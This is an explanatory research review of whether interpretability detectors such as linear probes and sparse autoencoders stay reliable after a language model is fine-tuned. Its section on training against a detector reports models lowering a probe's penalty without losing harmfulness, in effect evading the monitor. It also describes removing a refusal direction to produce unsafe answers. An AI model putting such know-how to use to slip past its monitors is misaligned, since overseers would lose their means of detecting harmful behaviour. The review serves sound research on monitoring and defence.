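If the strength changes in this way, the probe's AUROC stays perfect, because AUROC depends only on which cases score higher. A researcher who checked only AUROC would miss that the alarm had stopped working.

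Further training usually changes a feature's direction only partially. If the direction rotates by an angle θ, the old probe measures a fraction cos θ of the gap between the two groups, which is 87% at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

### Reusing a probe on a later model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured both the rotation and the loss of accuracy. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words.

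The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. For the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the gap between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82–86% expected from rotation alone. This is good evidence that the probes still rank prompts well, but it doesn't show that their old thresholds still work.

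In one case, a probe for what a model believes did much worse after further training. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on synthetic documents that describe an invented reality. They then used a probe fitted to the original model to tell statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

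The probe may have been working correctly, though, because the training had also changed what the model treated as real. The model put the chance that the Tyrell Corporation from the film *Blade Runner* is real at 3% before the training and 53% after. A probe that tracks a model's beliefs should become less accurate about the world when the model does. But Llama-3.3-70B also became much worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones in its answers, yet the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. A stable score therefore doesn't prove that a probe is still tracking the model's beliefs.

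### Similar activations, different latents

Researchers could try to avoid testing each detector by measuring how much the activations have changed overall. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, shows how misleading this can be. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, separately on four tasks. For each, he compared activations on the same texts before and after training, using cosine similarity. He then passed both sets through an SAE trained on the original model and compared the latents in the same way. These are the results for an early layer and a late one, with an SAE of about 262,000 latents:

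| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Even at a cosine of 0.96, two activations of equal length differ by √(2 × 0.04), or 28% of their length. The part that matters can also change more than the overall cosine suggests. Suppose 90% of every activation's squared length lies along one direction that training doesn't change. If the remaining parts have a cosine of c, the overall cosine is 0.9 + 0.1c, so an overall cosine of 0.96 means that c is only 0.6. Chopra didn't measure whether this happened in Gemma, but it is plausible, since Delisle and Tan found similarly dominant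 directions in many language models.

However, the latent score can exaggerate change because these SAEs set a latent to zero when it falls below a threshold. Suppose ten latents with perpendicular directions each have a value of 1.05 and a threshold of 1, and training lowers four of them to 0.95. The cosine between the old and new values is 0.999 before the threshold is applied, but 0.77 afterwards because the four lowered latents become zero. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would help show how much of the divergence comes from thresholds.

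SAE error might also explain part of the result. Chopra argues that the latents must reflect a real change in the model because the SAE stayed the same. But an SAE fitted to the old activations may describe the new ones badly, and he doesn't report its reconstruction error on the fine-tuned models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives some idea of how large that error could be. When researchers removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the variance that its official SAE left unexplained rose from 1.1% to between 2.4% and 7.7%, depending on how they chose the weights. Fine-tuning changes a model differently from pruning, so the error on Chopra's models could be larger or smaller.

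Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers most, because it switched 30 latents on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These counts are weak evidence, because his method takes the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By his own cosine measurements, the latents changed more at layer 22.

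### Feature drift

If an old SAE still reconstructs the new activations well, a change in its latents is easier to interpret. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the matching chat models. Switching from ordinary web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. So the change of text added more error than the change of model.

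Features learned from a base model may not transfer to a version that has been trained further. Tsatsos describes a 2024 experiment in which Connor Kissane and colleagues used an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to reconstruct the chat model's activations. It recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss, almost as much as the 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. But for the first version of Gemma 2B, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

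Galichin and colleagues use *feature drift* to mean that a model keeps its existing features but activates them in different contexts or with different strengths. To look for it, they selected tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13–17% of all tokens. They divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE allows 100 active latents per token, so the two models typically shared roughly 18 to 67 of them on the selected tokens.

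The base SAE still described the chat activations fairly well. Its squared error on these tokens was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. But this comparison favors the SAE, because the researchers chose tokens on which that distance was large. Some latents near the cutoff would also have swapped places after any small change.

The evidence is stronger for refusal, which they studied in Gemma-2-2B as follows:

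1. Find the chat model's refusal direction, using the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests.
2. Find the 64 SAE latents whose activity increases most on harmful requests in the chat model, and do the same for the base model.
3. Combine each set of latents to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.
4. Remove each approximation from the chat model's activations on harmful requests, or add it on harmless ones, and observe the answers.

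Only five latents appeared in both sets. Removing the direction built from the chat set reduced the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the direction built from the base set left about 70% of answers safe. Adding the chat set's direction made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests, while adding the base set's direction made it refuse fewer than 5%. The chat set's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so an approximate reconstruction was enough to control the behaviour.

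This shows that the base SAE's latents can describe a mechanism the model acquired later. An interpreter who kept the old labels might not realise that some of these latents now help cause refusals. The evidence covers one behaviour in one model. The chat model also received requests in its conversation format, while the base model received them in a plain format, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets.

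### Training on a detector's score

These experiments did not use the detector in the training that changed the model. Developers can also use the detector's score as a training signal, but many researchers are wary of this because the model may learn to evade the detector while keeping the behaviour. Developers would then have lost a way of noticing the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, discussed this concern in 2025 under the name "the most forbidden technique".

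*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from September, tested what happens to the detector. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed to be less harmful, and Qwen3-14B to be more honest. At each step, the model wrote answers, and a probe gave each token's activation a score z, where a positive score indicated harm or dishonesty. The penalty was

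max(0, 1 + z),

which is zero only when z is −1 or lower. A second penalty discouraged changes in how the model answered ordinary requests.

When the probe stayed fixed, its penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved to the safe side of the probe's threshold but remained separable. This is the change in strength described in the two-number example. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmfulness fell much further. Qwen's honesty score on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

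They then fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. The AUROC on held-out examples was almost the same as before training:

| Model and property | Original model | Trained with one linear probe | Trained with 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

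So the information had not disappeared. But the labelled answers in this test came from existing datasets, not from the newly trained models. The result shows that the models' activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch harmful answers the models write themselves. Training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

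The improvement in behaviour was uneven too. The models trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright. They sometimes gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish when asked about explosives, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. The honesty training didn't have this side effect.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) got better results with a frozen reader. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. One set of probes found doubtful claims in the model's answers, and the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. A second set scored the retractions and corrections to provide a reward. During training, these reward probes read the activations of the original, frozen model as it processed text from the model being trained.

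This difference may explain why the frozen reader worked here. In the September experiment, a model could lower its penalty by changing its activations without changing its text. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the model could change its reward only by changing its text, although it might still find text that misled the reader.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model's ordinary answers, 35 from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 from the corrected claims themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by about 31%, so much of the benefit didn't depend on training.

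The reward probes worked about equally well on the trained model's own activations. The probes that found false claims had a precision of 85% and a recall of 56% on the trained model, at a threshold the researchers hadn't tuned for that model. Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation.

### Checking a detector after further training

The most informative check is to fit a new probe to the changed model and compare it with the old one on the same held-out texts. If only the new probe works, the model still represents the information, but differently. If both rank the texts well but the old one flags too many or too few, its threshold needs adjusting. If both fail, the information may have disappeared, but it could also be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

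Even if a refitted probe performs well, it needs to be compared with a classifier that sees only the words. Any working language model will retain some trace of alarming words, so a new probe might do well just by detecting them. In the September experiment, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe. Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 AUROC on XSTest but by only 0.03–0.20 on prompts from other sources.

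Comparing the old and new directions helps explain a failure, but the angle between them needs a baseline. Updated probes in the September experiment rotated by up to about 90 degrees, which may overstate how far the concept moved, because many directions can separate the same two groups. Fitting two probes to the same model from different random starts would show how much the direction varies without further training. Tsatsos used 38 directions for properties unrelated to safety as another baseline, and found that they rotated about as much as the safety direction when the base models became reasoning models. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy.

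A failed transfer doesn't always mean the model works differently. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained with one prompt scored 0.77–0.83 on activations from that prompt, but 0.16–0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt to the task. Padding the original prompt to the same length caused a similar drop. A fair comparison therefore uses text of the same length and format for both models.

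Finally, the test should include data from a source not used to fit the probe. On 2,474 prompts from other collections, the AUROC of Tsatsos's transferred probes changed by only −0.015 to +0.053, which supports his conclusion about reuse. But the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the September experiment, the dishonesty probe scored 0.99 on data like its training examples and 0.73 on MASK, even before the model was trained against it. Comparing only the old and new models would have missed both weaknesses, because the probes already had them on the original models.
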